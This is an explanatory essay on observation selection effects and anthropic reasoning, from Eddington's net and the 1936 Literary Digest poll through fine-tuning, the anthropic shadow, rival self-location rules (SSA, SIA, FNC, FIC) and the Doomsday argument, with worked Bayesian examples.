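# Observer-selection arguments and what self-awareness can show

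## What is an observation selection effect?

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only an observer in a suitable place and time can have that evidence. For example, people were bound to find that their planet supports life, because a lifeless planet has no observers. Anthropic reasoning is inference that takes such effects into account. It developed in cosmology in the 1960s and 1970s, and philosophers now treat it as part of epistemology, the study of knowledge and evidence. It bears on how common life is in the universe and on what a thinking being may conclude from the fact that it exists and knows that it exists.

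### Ordinary selection effects

Most selection effects have nothing to do with the existence of observers. The standard illustration comes from *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), in which the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington imagined a student of sea life casting a net that lets anything under two inches slip through. The student looks over the catch and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. Every later catch will fit this conclusion, however often he casts. The philosopher C. D. Broad explained in *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science* that anyone who had noticed the mesh could have worked out the result without fishing, and would have seen that it holds only of fish the net can catch. Eddington meant the analogy to support a much larger claim, that one could deduce all the fundamental laws of physics, and even numbers such as the ratio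 of the proton's mass to the electron's, from the way human senses and intellects work. Broad thought readers might find this "a large order", and later writers on selection effects have used the net example without trying to deduce physics in this way.

Real filters are harder to identify. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly that had correctly predicted the previous five presidential elections, mailed about ten million postcards asking people how they would vote. Nearly 2.4 million came back. The final tally, reproduced on the teaching site History Matters, was 1,293,669 for the Republican Alf Landon and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt then won the election with 61 percent of the vote.

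The usual explanation is that the magazine took its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registrations and so missed the poor, who favoured Roosevelt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives this explanation in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, but adds in a note that failure to reply did as much damage. In *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, Dominic Lusinchi (2012) reanalysed a Gallup survey from May 1937 that asked people whether they had received a *Digest* card and whether they had returned it. After reweighting the answers to fit the known election result, he found that 53.9 percent of people with a telephone, a car or both had favoured Roosevelt. The poll underestimated Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote by 19.6 points, and Lusinchi attributes 5.9 of those points to the mailing list and 13.7 to differences between people who replied and people who did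 not. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters had returned their cards, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

That division is only an estimate. The Gallup interviewers did not draw a random sample, and an earlier analysis of the same survey, which Lusinchi discusses, attributed about 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. On both analyses, the magazine would have picked the right winner if everyone had replied, and the replies reached it through a filter connected with what it wanted to measure. More postcards would not have helped, but knowing about the filter would have. Lohr and Brick (2017), in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, found that the magazine could have corrected its forecast with information it had collected about how the same people voted in the previous election.

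### When the filter is the observer's own existence

Researchers can replace a net or a postal survey with another instrument, but whichever instrument they use, somebody has to be there to have the data. Bostrom reserves the term "observation selection effect" for biases that come from this precondition.

Bostrom's main example is life on Earth. The fact that intelligent life evolved here does not show that it evolves on most planets like this one. Even if it evolved on only one such planet in a billion, in a universe with a great many planets, every observer would still find themselves on a planet where it had evolved. Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey that asks every intelligent species whether intelligent life arose on its home planet. All of them would say yes, so we could not learn from their replies how easily life evolves unless we also knew how many species had answered and how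 many planets there were. The argument works only if intelligent life was likely to appear *somewhere*, whether it evolves easily or rarely. The existence of observers is evidence against a theory on which life is so improbable that the whole cosmos would most likely have none.

The word "anthropic" goes back to the cosmologist Brandon Carter (1974), in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*. Carter was reacting against what he saw as an exaggeration of Copernicus's lesson. He argued that we should not assume humans are at the centre of things, but that it does not follow that their situation is typical in every respect. His weak anthropic principle is that anyone interpreting what they observe must allow for the fact that their location, in time as well as space, is necessarily privileged to the extent that it must be "compatible with our existence as observers".

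Carter's illustration is a numerical coincidence, which he took from the physicist Robert Dicke. In units that set the basic physical constants to one, the universe expands at a rate of roughly 1 divided by 10^60, and a typical star contains roughly 10^60 protons and neutrons. Some physicists had taken such coincidences as a sign of exotic physics, such as a force of gravity that changes over time. Dicke instead explained this one by when observers could exist. Much earlier, stars had not yet made the heavy elements that life seems to need, and much later, few stars will still give out much energy. Observers should therefore expect to find the universe about as old as a typical star's lifetime, which ordinary physics puts at about 10^60 in the same units. Since the expansion rate is roughly one divided by the universe's age, this explains the coincidence without a new theory of gravity.

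Carter also stated a strong anthropic principle, that the universe and its fundamental constants must allow observers to exist at some stage. He called it more questionable, and thought it could serve as an explanation, rather than a prediction, only if there were many universes with different constants. Later authors added more versions, and Bostrom counts more than thirty "anthropic principles", many of them unrelated to selection effects. Bostrom considers the name "anthropic" a mistake, and Carter came to regret it, because the reasoning applies to observers of any sort, not just humans.

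### Weighing evidence that has come through a filter

We can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much a filter weakens a piece of evidence. Matthew Kotzen's *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (2012) uses a version of Eddington's net that can serve as an example once we add a few numbers. An angler wonders whether a lake holds mostly large fish or mostly small ones. Suppose large fish make up 80 percent of the stock on the first hypothesis and 20 percent on the second, and the angler initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 50 percent. These starting probabilities are called *priors*.

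Now the angler lands one large fish, using a fine net that holds fish of every size. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, so here the likelihoods are 0.8 for "mostly large" and 0.2 for "mostly small". Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other: in this case, 4. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

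posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying even odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, so the angler's *posterior* for "mostly large", the probability after taking in the evidence, is 80 percent.

Then the angler notices that the net's holes are too wide to hold a small fish. Suppose, as Kotzen does, that every cast is certain to bring up exactly one fish. With this net, that fish would be large whatever the lake was like. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Catching a hundred large fish wouldn't change them either, whereas with the fine net each of those fish would have multiplied the odds by 4.

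What a catch shows depends on exactly what the filter guarantees. Suppose the coarse net no longer succeeds on every cast, but meets one fish at random each time and comes up empty if the fish is small. Any fish in the net is still certain to be large, but there may be no fish in it. There will be one in 80 percent of casts if the lake holds mostly large fish and in 20 percent if it holds mostly small ones, so the ratio is back to 4. This is the arithmetic behind Bostrom's condition about the empty cosmos. Observers are certain to find conditions that permit observers, but it may not have been certain that there would be any observers. Much of the dispute over whether one's own existence is evidence is about whether it resembles a catch from a net that always succeeds or from one that can come up empty.

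Kotzen adds a further twist. Let an assistant who knows what is in the lake choose the net, and let him want the catch to come from the majority. He tends to hand over the coarse net if the fish are mostly large and the fine one if they are mostly small; say he does so nine times in ten. The angler receives a coarse net and brings up a large fish, with every cast certain to succeed as before. The fish's size says nothing, but the net does, because a coarse net was nine times more probable on the "mostly large" hypothesis. Kotzen's remedy is to treat the catch and the way it came about as a single piece of evidence:

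P(catch and net | hypothesis) = P(catch | hypothesis and net) × P(net | hypothesis)

When the choice of net has nothing to do with the lake, the last factor is the same for both hypotheses and drops out.

| How the large fish was caught | Likelihood, mostly large | Likelihood, mostly small | Ratio | Posterior, mostly large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine net | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| Coarse net, a fish on every cast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
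| Coarse net, sometimes empty | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| Coarse net, picked by the assistant | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% |

### Indexical information and reference classes

Assigning likelihoods requires first settling what the evidence is, which is less obvious with observers than in the fish example. The evidence could be that intelligent life evolved on some planet, or that it evolved on *this* planet. Bostrom notes that several philosophers read it the second way and conclude that it does favour the view that life evolves easily, but he disagrees.

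Words such as "this", "here", "now" and "I" carry indexical information, which is about who, where or when one is rather than what the world contains. A classic example from the philosopher John Perry shows that a person can know a lot about the world and still lack indexical information. The encyclopedia article *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells it. A man with amnesia named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a detailed account of the library and even a biography of Rudolf Lingens. However much he reads, he won't find his way out until he can also think "this place is aisle five" and "I am Lingens".

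In Perry's other example, he kept circling a supermarket counter looking for the shopper whose torn sack was leaking sugar, until he realised that the sack was his own. As Derek Ball explains in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts*, Perry concluded that he might have believed all along that Perry was making a mess, but only the thought "I am making a mess" led him to stop and deal with the sack.

Anthropic reasoning involves indexical information because a person who asks what their existence shows is asking about themselves. They have to decide which group to count themselves in, called the *reference class*. Under an influential rule, the self-sampling assumption, they should reason as if they were a random member of that class, so the answer can depend heavily on whom the class includes. Suppose one hypothesis is that a galaxy's only observers are a million humans, and another is that it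 also contains a billion observers of other kinds. If the reference class is humans, being human was certain under both hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If the class is all observers, being human had a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and about one in a thousand under the second, so it is strong evidence that humans are the galaxy's only observers.

### Experience, access and self-awareness

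The boundary is hard to draw partly because it is unclear what an observer has to be like. A camera records light but does not wonder why it exists. Most writers have a conscious being in mind, but the word "conscious" is unreliable too. The philosopher Ned Block calls consciousness a mongrel concept in *Some Concepts of Consciousness*. He explained in an interview with Neil Manson that such a concept has no scientific unity and leads people to run different things together.

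Block's main distinction is between phenomenal consciousness and access-consciousness, and self-consciousness is different from both. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, what it is like to be in a certain state. Daniel Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, quotes Block's full definition of access-consciousness, on which a state is access-conscious if its content is ready to serve as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech.

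A toothache can involve experience, access and self-awareness. The pain is the experience. The sufferer also has access to it, meaning that the information is available for reasoning and report, so they can tell the dentist which tooth hurts and decide to chew on the other side. If they also think "I am the one in pain, and I am working out what to do about it", that is self-awareness, the ability to represent oneself as the one who is experiencing and reasoning. A newborn baby may well feel pain without being able to have such a thought. Whether experience ever occurs without access is more contentious, and some philosophers and scientists hold that the two cannot occur separately.

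In arguments about observers, people often use "awareness" without specifying whether they mean self-awareness or awareness in the basic sense, which is experience of any kind. The difference matters because someone can hardly ask what their own existence shows without being self-aware, but the conclusions people draw often concern every being that has experiences.

Three claims combine these ideas. The first is that a person's own awareness is evidence about the world, such as how many aware beings there are or what they are like. The second is that awareness requires goals, though the sense of "goal" could be as weak as keeping a bodily state steady or as strong as deliberate planning. The third is an objection that this style of argument proves too much, because reasoning of the same form would also establish false or absurd conclusions.

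## Is the fact that I exist evidence of anything?

A person's own existence may be evidence about the world, even though nobody can check whether they exist and find that they don't. "If I observe anything, an observer exists" is trivially true on every hypothesis, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. The much stronger claim that my existence is not evidence of anything doesn't follow from it. My existence may have been much more probable on some hypotheses than on others, and then the likelihood ratio is not 1.

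Suppose a patient goes under anaesthetic knowing that one of two surgeons will operate, each with equal probability. One loses 1 percent of such patients and the other loses 90 percent. If she wakes up, she can be 91 percent sure that she had the better surgeon, because waking up was 9.9 times more probable with that one (0.99 divided by 0.1). She could never have found out that she had died, but this doesn't weaken her evidence.

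### The firing squad

Philosophers usually argue about this with John Leslie's example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen. They all fire, and he finds himself alive. Can he conclude that they meant to miss?

Suppose there are twelve marksmen, and each, when trying to hit, misses one time in ten, independently of the others. The probability that all twelve miss by accident is then one in a trillion. If they mean to miss, the prisoner is certain to survive. Suppose too that before the shots he put the odds that they meant to miss at a million to one against. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of a trillion makes them a million to one in favour.

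The philosopher Elliott Sober objected to this kind of reasoning in cosmology, where people infer a designer from the fact that the universe permits life. He held that an observation selection effect spoils the inference, because observers could not have found themselves in a universe without life. On his view, people should take their own existence for granted before they ask how probable the evidence is. If the prisoner likewise takes it for granted that he is alive to look, he is certain to see that he survived, whatever the marksmen intended. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at a million to one against mercy.

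Jonathan Weisberg replied in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that this view would force Sober to reject plainly correct inferences in everyday cases. He argued that Sober was confused about which information to treat as background. The prisoner may assume that he will see the outcome only if he survives, but this is equally true whether the squad means to spare him or kill him, so assuming it doesn't favor either possibility. His actual survival is a further fact, which is very surprising if the marksmen were trying to kill him.

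| What the prisoner takes for granted | Probability of survival if they meant to miss | Probability of survival if they meant to hit | Ratio | Resulting odds of mercy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I will see the outcome only if I survive" | 1 | 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 1 million to 1 in favour |
| "I survived", with odds from before the shots | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 million to 1 against |

Bayes' theorem allows the prisoner to treat his survival as background, provided he does so throughout. He must then start from the odds of mercy *given that he survived*, which are already a million to one in favour, and a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. He gets the other answer only if he assumes his survival when working out the likelihoods but ignores it when setting the prior odds. Sober framed the design argument as a comparison of likelihoods alone, so the background information is lost because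 there are no prior odds to include it.

A guard watching from the wall would have seen a corpse if the marksmen had hit the prisoner, so no selection effect stops him from concluding that they missed on purpose. The prisoner knows everything about the volley that the guard knows, so it would be strange if they still had to disagree after sharing their evidence.

Selection can cancel evidence in other cases. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and learns that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. He has learned little about the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have good evidence for the diet. The prisoner is more like someone picked in youth, because nobody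 chose him for having survived.

Sober's side can point out that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could form a view about his chances, whereas nobody existed before the universe to do so. Schell (2014), in *Cosmological Fine-Tuning and the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy*, notes that Sober argued in 2009 for treating the existence of observers as background information when the question is about the cosmos. But a prior need not be an opinion that somebody once held. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, treat priors as measures of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and say that no actual thinker could have started from them. Ordinary cases support this view. If a woman learns that her parents were using one of two contraceptives when they conceived her, and that one fails far more often than the other, she has good reason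 to think they were using the less reliable one, even though she had no opinions before she was conceived.

### Fine-tuning and the other universes

The prisoner might instead have concluded that there were a huge number of executions that day, so somebody was bound to survive by luck. This seems a much worse inference than that he was shown mercy, and cosmologists and philosophers disagree about whether a similar inference is sound.

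Life seems possible only if several physical constants, and some of the universe's initial conditions, fall within very narrow ranges. This is called fine-tuning. Some people take it as evidence of a designer, and others as evidence of a multiverse, a vast collection of universes with different constants, a few of which happen to permit life.

Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that inferring many universes resembles the inverse gambler's fallacy. A gambler commits this fallacy when he sees a double six and concludes that the dice have probably been rolled many times that night. This is a mistake because the chance of a double six on *this* roll is 1 in 36 however many rolls came before. The philosopher Philip Goff writes in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?* that Hacking directed this argument at the physicist John Wheeler's theory of an oscillating universe, and that Roger White later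 extended it to multiverses of every kind.

White's objection is easiest to see with small numbers. Suppose any given universe has a 10 percent chance of permitting life, and that there is either one universe or four. The probability that *some* universe permits life is 10 percent if there is one and about 34 percent if there are four, a ratio of 3.4. But we know more specifically that *this* universe permits life. White put the probability of that at 10 percent on both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1. He also denied that we may ignore this specific evidence and use only the weaker fact that some universe permits life. In his example, he feels sick and somebody suggests that Adam might have got drunk last night. Hearing only that someone was sick might support the suggestion slightly, but knowing that he himself is the sick one gives it no support.

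Even if White's objection is right, life in this universe would still count in favour of a designer, or of an undiscovered law that makes life probable, because either would raise the chance of life *here*. He denied only that adding other universes would raise that chance.

Leslie answered Hacking by changing the story so that the gambler waits outside until someone rolls a double six and calls him in. The gambler then has evidence of many rolls, since he was more likely to be called in if there were many. White thought this didn't describe our situation, because we weren't waiting for one of many universes to become habitable. He held that we could not have existed in any universe but this one.

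Goff defends White in *Why the Multiverse Can’t Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022) with a case in which someone's existence does depend on a dice roll. Jane learns that her mother's fertility doctor rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg, and went ahead only because five sixes came up. Goff thinks Jane would plainly commit a fallacy if she concluded that many doctors have been rolling dice, most of them without success, since other doctors' rolls don't make her mother's doctor any more likely to roll five sixes.

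### Replies to White

Nick Bostrom noticed an odd consequence of White's figures. In the example above, learning that some universe permits life favours four universes over one by a factor of 3.4. Since White's final ratio is 1, learning next that this universe permits life must favour one universe over four by the same factor. It is hard to see why it should, unless this universe is special in some way.

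In White's model this universe is special, because it exists whether there is one universe or four, while the others exist only if there are four. Several philosophers have therefore proposed treating all possible universes alike. If the actual universes are a random selection from the possible ones, this universe was four times more likely to exist given four universes than given one. Schell objects that the factor of four comes just from this universe existing. It would be the same if every possible universe were full of life, so the fine-tuning argument would not depend on fine-tuning.

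*Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* (Bradley 2009) argues that the answer depends on how we came to observe this universe rather than another. Schell develops the idea with an urn that holds either one ball or ten. For each ball, one coin toss decided whether it was white or black, and another decided whether it was glossy or matte. Someone takes out a glossy white ball. If they drew at random, this is no evidence of how many balls there are, because the probability of drawing a glossy white ball was one in four either way. If they were looking for a glossy white ball and would have taken one if there were any, the result favours ten balls over one by a factor of 3.8. If they wanted any white ball and didn't care about the finish, the factor is 2.0.

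Observers are like someone who looks for a white ball and ignores its finish. They are bound to find themselves in a universe with observers, if there is one, but which one is a matter of luck. If they may reason as though they were randomly chosen observers, the evidence favors many universes to the extent that having many makes it more likely that observers exist at all. In the example, that gives 3.4 again, and the figure depends on how rare life is, as it should in a fine-tuning argument.

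Isaacs and colleagues find a gap earlier in White's reasoning. Suppose universes have numbers stamped on the outside, where nobody inside can see them, and someone lives in Universe One. Universe One may well have a 10 percent chance of permitting life. But he can't tell that he lives in Universe One, so it doesn't follow that he should assign a 10 percent prior probability to *his* universe permitting life. White later regretted putting the argument in terms of a name for our universe, and restated it in terms of what he himself would observe.

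Assessing the restated version requires a rule for weighing evidence about oneself. Philosophers don't agree on one, so Isaacs and colleagues tried three. In their model, the prior probability of four universes is one third, and otherwise there is only one. Each universe is a room in one of four colours, with at most one person in it. Someone finds themselves in a black room. The table gives the factor by which this favours four universes under each rule.

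| Rule | Every room has a person | Each room has a 10% chance of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how probable it is that *somebody* has this evidence | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Self-indication, which favours hypotheses with more observers | 4 | 4 |
| Self-sampling, which treats oneself as a random observer | 1 | 3.4 |

When people are rare, all three rules favour four universes, raising their probability from 33 percent to between 63 and 67 percent. White anticipated a reply based on self-indication and objected that finer tuning would then weaken the case for many universes. He was mistaken, because rarer life lowers the expected number of observers in the same proportion on both hypotheses, so self-indication still favours four universes by a factor of four. But he was right that fine-tuning adds no support for many universes under that rule. The paper also proves that any other rule meeting a few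 modest conditions will favour the multiverse, provided that the properties of each universe don't depend on those of the others.

This doesn't settle the matter, because the same rules would generally let Jane infer that there are many dice-rolling doctors. That inference is less absurd than it sounds, since a person who discovers that she owes her life to such a doctor has some reason to suspect that there are others. Still, anyone who is convinced that Jane is committing a fallacy has a reason to reject the rules, and all three have other problems. Ruyant (2024), in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, also concludes that there are reasons to resist the argument for a multiverse, but that White's objection isn't one of them.

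### Catastrophes that nobody could look back on

The record of past disasters raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Geologists can find traces of asteroid impacts and giant eruptions, but no one will ever find that one of them wiped out all life on Earth. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow, and argued that the record therefore makes deadly events look rarer than they are.

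In one example, each period has a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives an eruption only one time in ten. Life then has a 55 percent chance of surviving each period, which includes a 5 percent chance that an eruption occurs and life survives it. Among histories that leave survivors, eruptions therefore occur in only one period in 11. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' record.

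Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion that survivors should raise their estimates. Suppose people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. They have two pieces of evidence: that life survived, and that it survived with two eruptions on record.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Which it favours |
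|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 22 periods | 2 in a million | 15% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 78,800 |
| Two eruptions, given that life survived | 28% | 1.9% | 1 in 2, by a factor of 15.3 |
| Both together | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.28% | 1 in 11, by a factor of 5,150 |

Considered alone, the survivors' record is evidence of a higher risk, the effect Ćirković and his colleagues described. But survival itself is much stronger evidence of a low one. Together they favour 1 in 11 over the higher rate by a factor of 5,150, exactly as two heads in 22 tosses would for a coin of unknown bias. This is what Thomas means by saying that the two effects cancel out. The evidence remains strong, and it supports a rate close to the one on record. The result matches the coin's because, once the number of eruptions is fixed at two, the probability that life survived both is 1 in 100 however common eruptions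 are, so survival provides no further evidence of how common they are.

Thomas tests whether it matters that the survivors could not have seen anything else by comparing Jack, an Earthling, with Jill, a Martian living at the same time. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had sterilised the Earth, so she could have discovered that one had. She and Jack know the same history, and differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no way for that difference to bear on how often eruptions happen, so he concludes that they should give the same estimate.

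Thomas finds a version of Sober's mistake in published estimates of extinction risk. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that humanity's 200,000 years of survival support an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a risk of 7 in 100,000. They then worried that observers might need a long time to evolve, in which case any observers would have a long past. If observers need the whole 200,000 years, their corrected calculation gives survival a probability of 1 on every hypothesis, so survival no longer favors any of them. Thomas points out that this calculation assumes humans lasted long enough to become observers, which is strong evidence of low risk. When he counts it as evidence, he gets the original factor of a million again.

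His argument is persuasive for a single planet. It rests on the principle that people should normally match their expectations to the known chances, though he expects some philosophers to dispute how he applies it. The case is harder if countless planets face the same risk, because some would survive even if eruptions were frequent. If observers on those planets reason as random members of the group that has survived equally long, they should take survival for granted. That removes the factor of 78,800 and leaves the factor of 15.3 in favour of frequent eruptions. On that assumption the anthropic shadow is real, so the dispute depends on how to reason from being one observer among many.

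### Must observers see a world that can support them?

An observer must be in a world that can support at least one observer, if only for a moment, but it doesn't follow that they will *see* such a world. A person asleep in bed can dream of standing on an airless moon, and it is logically possible for an observer's whole experience to be like that.

Physics may allow observers to form by chance. In a large enough universe, random movements of matter, or radiation from black holes, would occasionally assemble a working brain. Bostrom calls these brains freak observers. He writes in *Observation Selection Theory Applied* that the first conscious brain to form this way would most likely be in a bizarre psychedelic state. Hardly any would have orderly memories and a consistent picture of their surroundings. Observers who evolved, by contrast, tend to have beliefs that reflect the universe they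 live in.

What people see can be evidence even after they take their own existence for granted. Astronomers measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If the true temperature were quite different, a big enough universe would still contain a few deluded observers who thought they had measured 2.7, so the fact that *someone* has made this observation is hardly evidence about which temperature is right. But only a minute fraction of observers would be deluded in that way, and Bostrom concludes that a person who sees 2.7 has strong evidence that the figure is right. This reasoning works only if the person compares themselves with observers whose experiences differ at least slightly from their own. If they counted only observers with exactly the same experience, everyone in the group would see 2.7 whatever the true temperature, and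 the measurement would not favour any particular temperature.

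## How should I reason from being one observer among many?

Someone reasoning as one observer among many needs a rule for turning numbers of observers into probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *A Stranger Priority?* (2022) starts with a case that is hard to dispute. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in separate white rooms. If the coin lands heads, one person gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones. If it lands tails, all ten get red ones. Someone who wakes up in a red jacket should lower their probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/11, because a red jacket is ten times as likely if the coin landed tails.

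Now suppose that God hands out only red jackets, and creates one person on heads and ten on tails. Waking up is no longer obviously evidence about the coin. Somebody would wake up in a red jacket either way, which suggests that the probability of heads should stay at 1/2. But any particular person arguably had ten times the chance of being created on tails as on heads, which again suggests 1/11.

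### Four rules

Each rule below multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by a weight. The products are then scaled to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. In the weights, *r* is the number of observers in the reference class if the hypothesis is true, and *n* is the number of observers who would then have the same evidence as the reasoner. The reasoner can't tell which of these *n* observers they are. The last column applies each rule to the coin that decides between one person and ten.

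| Rule | Weight | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling assumption (SSA) | n / r | 1/2 |
| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | n | 1/11 |
| Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) | probability that someone with exactly these memories exists | 1/11 |
| Full indexical conditioning (FIC) | the FNC probability × the probability of being the observer selected | 1/2 |

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) developed the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to address the problem of freak observers. People can trust their measurements only if they may suppose that they are typical. Someone using SSA takes their own existence for granted and considers how common their evidence would be among observers. SSA's main weakness is that the answer depends on a reference class that the rule doesn't specify.

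The self-indication assumption drops *r*. The reasoning is that a particular person might never have existed, and had more chances to exist if there were more people in their position. The essay *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* defends it as ordinary updating on evidence that everyone has. The main objection is that a theory can gain any amount of support just by positing more people.

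The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, thought both assumptions were ad hoc. He proposed instead that people should condition on everything they remember, except the indexical fact that the memories are theirs. A weather forecaster can safely ignore the name of her kindergarten teacher, but including it would do no harm. Neal would include everything when it is unclear what matters.

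One of his examples shows why the details matter. A woman joins an experiment that has anywhere from 1 to 20 subjects, with each number equally likely. Every subject tosses a coin three times, and she gets heads, tails, tails. If all she takes into account is that *some* subject got that sequence, 20 subjects gain on 1 subject by a factor of 7.4. That can't be right, since any other sequence would have given the same factor and she was bound to get one of them. Her full memories are so specific that hardly anybody else could share them. If each of *n* subjects has a tiny probability ε of having exactly those memories, the probability that someone has them is

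1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε

and the factor becomes 20, which is just the ratio of the numbers of subjects. Since ε is the same on every hypothesis, it drops out. FNC therefore normally agrees with SIA, and it needs no reference class.

It fails in a universe so large that it contains every possible set of memories, because the weight is then 1 on every hypothesis and no observation could count for or against any of them. Neal sets such universes aside for most of his puzzles, arguing that extreme thought experiments have produced spurious paradoxes before. Carlsmith agrees with earlier critics that this is unjustified, because the universe may be that large.

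Neal also mentioned an indexical alternative, which Brewer, Lewis and Goodman work out in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026). Their reasoner, Alice, takes as her evidence that someone with exactly her memories exists and that she was the observer selected from all those who exist. The selection doesn't have to be physical. In their example, a professor writes a program that analyses its user's memories. If the universe contains *r* observers, the professor can't predict which of them will be using the program, so each has a probability of 1/*r*.

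Multiplying nε by 1/*r* gives SSA's weight times the constant ε. Unlike SSA, FIC doesn't start by assuming that Alice exists, so it counts against hypotheses on which there would probably have been no observers. FIC is meant to use all of Alice's evidence while recognising that the evidence could have been someone else's. But it also leads to most of SSA's surprising predictions, including the one that made these rules famous.

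### The Doomsday argument

The cosmologist Brandon Carter devised the Doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. Ćirković's *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* explains it with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. Nobody knows which urn is which. Someone draws ball number 7 from the left urn. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten if the urn is the small one and one in a million if it is the large one, so the probability that the left urn is the small one rises from 50 percent to 99.999 percent.

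People can be numbered too, in order of birth. Leslie estimates that someone alive today is roughly the 60 billionth human. Suppose that humanity will either die out after 200 billion people have lived or settle other planets and reach 200 trillion, a thousand times as many. Suppose also that a person considers the risks from asteroids, wars and other threats, and gives the short future a probability of 1 percent.

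Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all humans as the reference class, the probability of being the 60 billionth human is 1 in 200 billion if the future is short and 1 in 200 trillion if it is long. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000 in favor of a short future, which turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into 1,000 to 99. The probability of a short future rises from 1 percent to 91 percent without any new information about asteroids or wars.

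SIA leaves the figure at 1 percent because each future contains exactly one person with this birth rank, so *n* is 1 in both. Many writers describe this as a cancellation. A person's existence first favours the long future by a factor of 1,000, because it has a thousand times as many people, and the low birth rank then favours the short future by the same factor. Ćirković credits Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) with showing that the two effects always cancel exactly, but he still considers SIA an ad hoc way of escaping an unwelcome conclusion. Carlsmith answers by skipping both steps. If the rule counts only people who share the reasoner's evidence, the long future has no initial advantage to cancel.

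FNC and FIC differ here by a single factor. Let *N* be the number of humans who will ever live and *k* Alice's birth rank. Her rank is among her memories, so there is only one place in history where she could turn up. If history gets that far, the person born there has all her other characteristics with probability ε. If it ends earlier, she can't exist. FNC stops at this point:

P(Alice exists) = ε if N ≥ k, and 0 if N < k

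FIC goes on to ask how probable it is that Alice, out of everyone who ever lives, is the one selected. That is 1/*N*, so the complete likelihood is

P(Alice exists and is selected) = ε/N if N ≥ k, and 0 if N < k

Leaving Alice's birth rank out of her description would not change this. She could turn up in *N* places, so the existence term would grow to Nε. But the probability that she had rank *k* would be 1/*N*, which cancels the extra factor of *N*.

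| Rule | Likelihood, 200 billion people | Likelihood, 200 trillion people | Ratio | Probability of the short future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion | 1,000 | 91% |
| SIA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| FNC | ε | ε | 1 | 1% |
| FIC | ε / 200 billion | ε / 200 trillion | 1,000 | 91% |

The gap is just as wide if there are more than two possible futures. Suppose the 60 billionth human has no idea how large *N* will be and gives equal prior probability to every tenfold range up to 10^18, Ćirković's figure for a humanity that has spread through the galaxy. Under FNC, they should be 82 percent sure that the total will exceed 1.2 trillion, twenty times their own rank. Under FIC, they should put that probability at only 5 percent.

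One argument for the 5 percent is that if everybody who ever lived guessed that humanity's total would be less than twenty times their own birth rank, 95 percent of them would be right, whatever the total turned out to be. Only the first twentieth would be wrong. A second count supports SIA and FNC instead. It considers a hundred histories, one short and 99 long, to match the prior of 1 percent. Each history has one 60 billionth person, and only one of those hundred people lives in the short history. This count uses more of what Alice knows, because she compares herself only with people who have her birth rank. But it treats the 1 percent as a frequency across many histories, and a defender of SSA can object that there is only one history and that Alice is one of the people in it.

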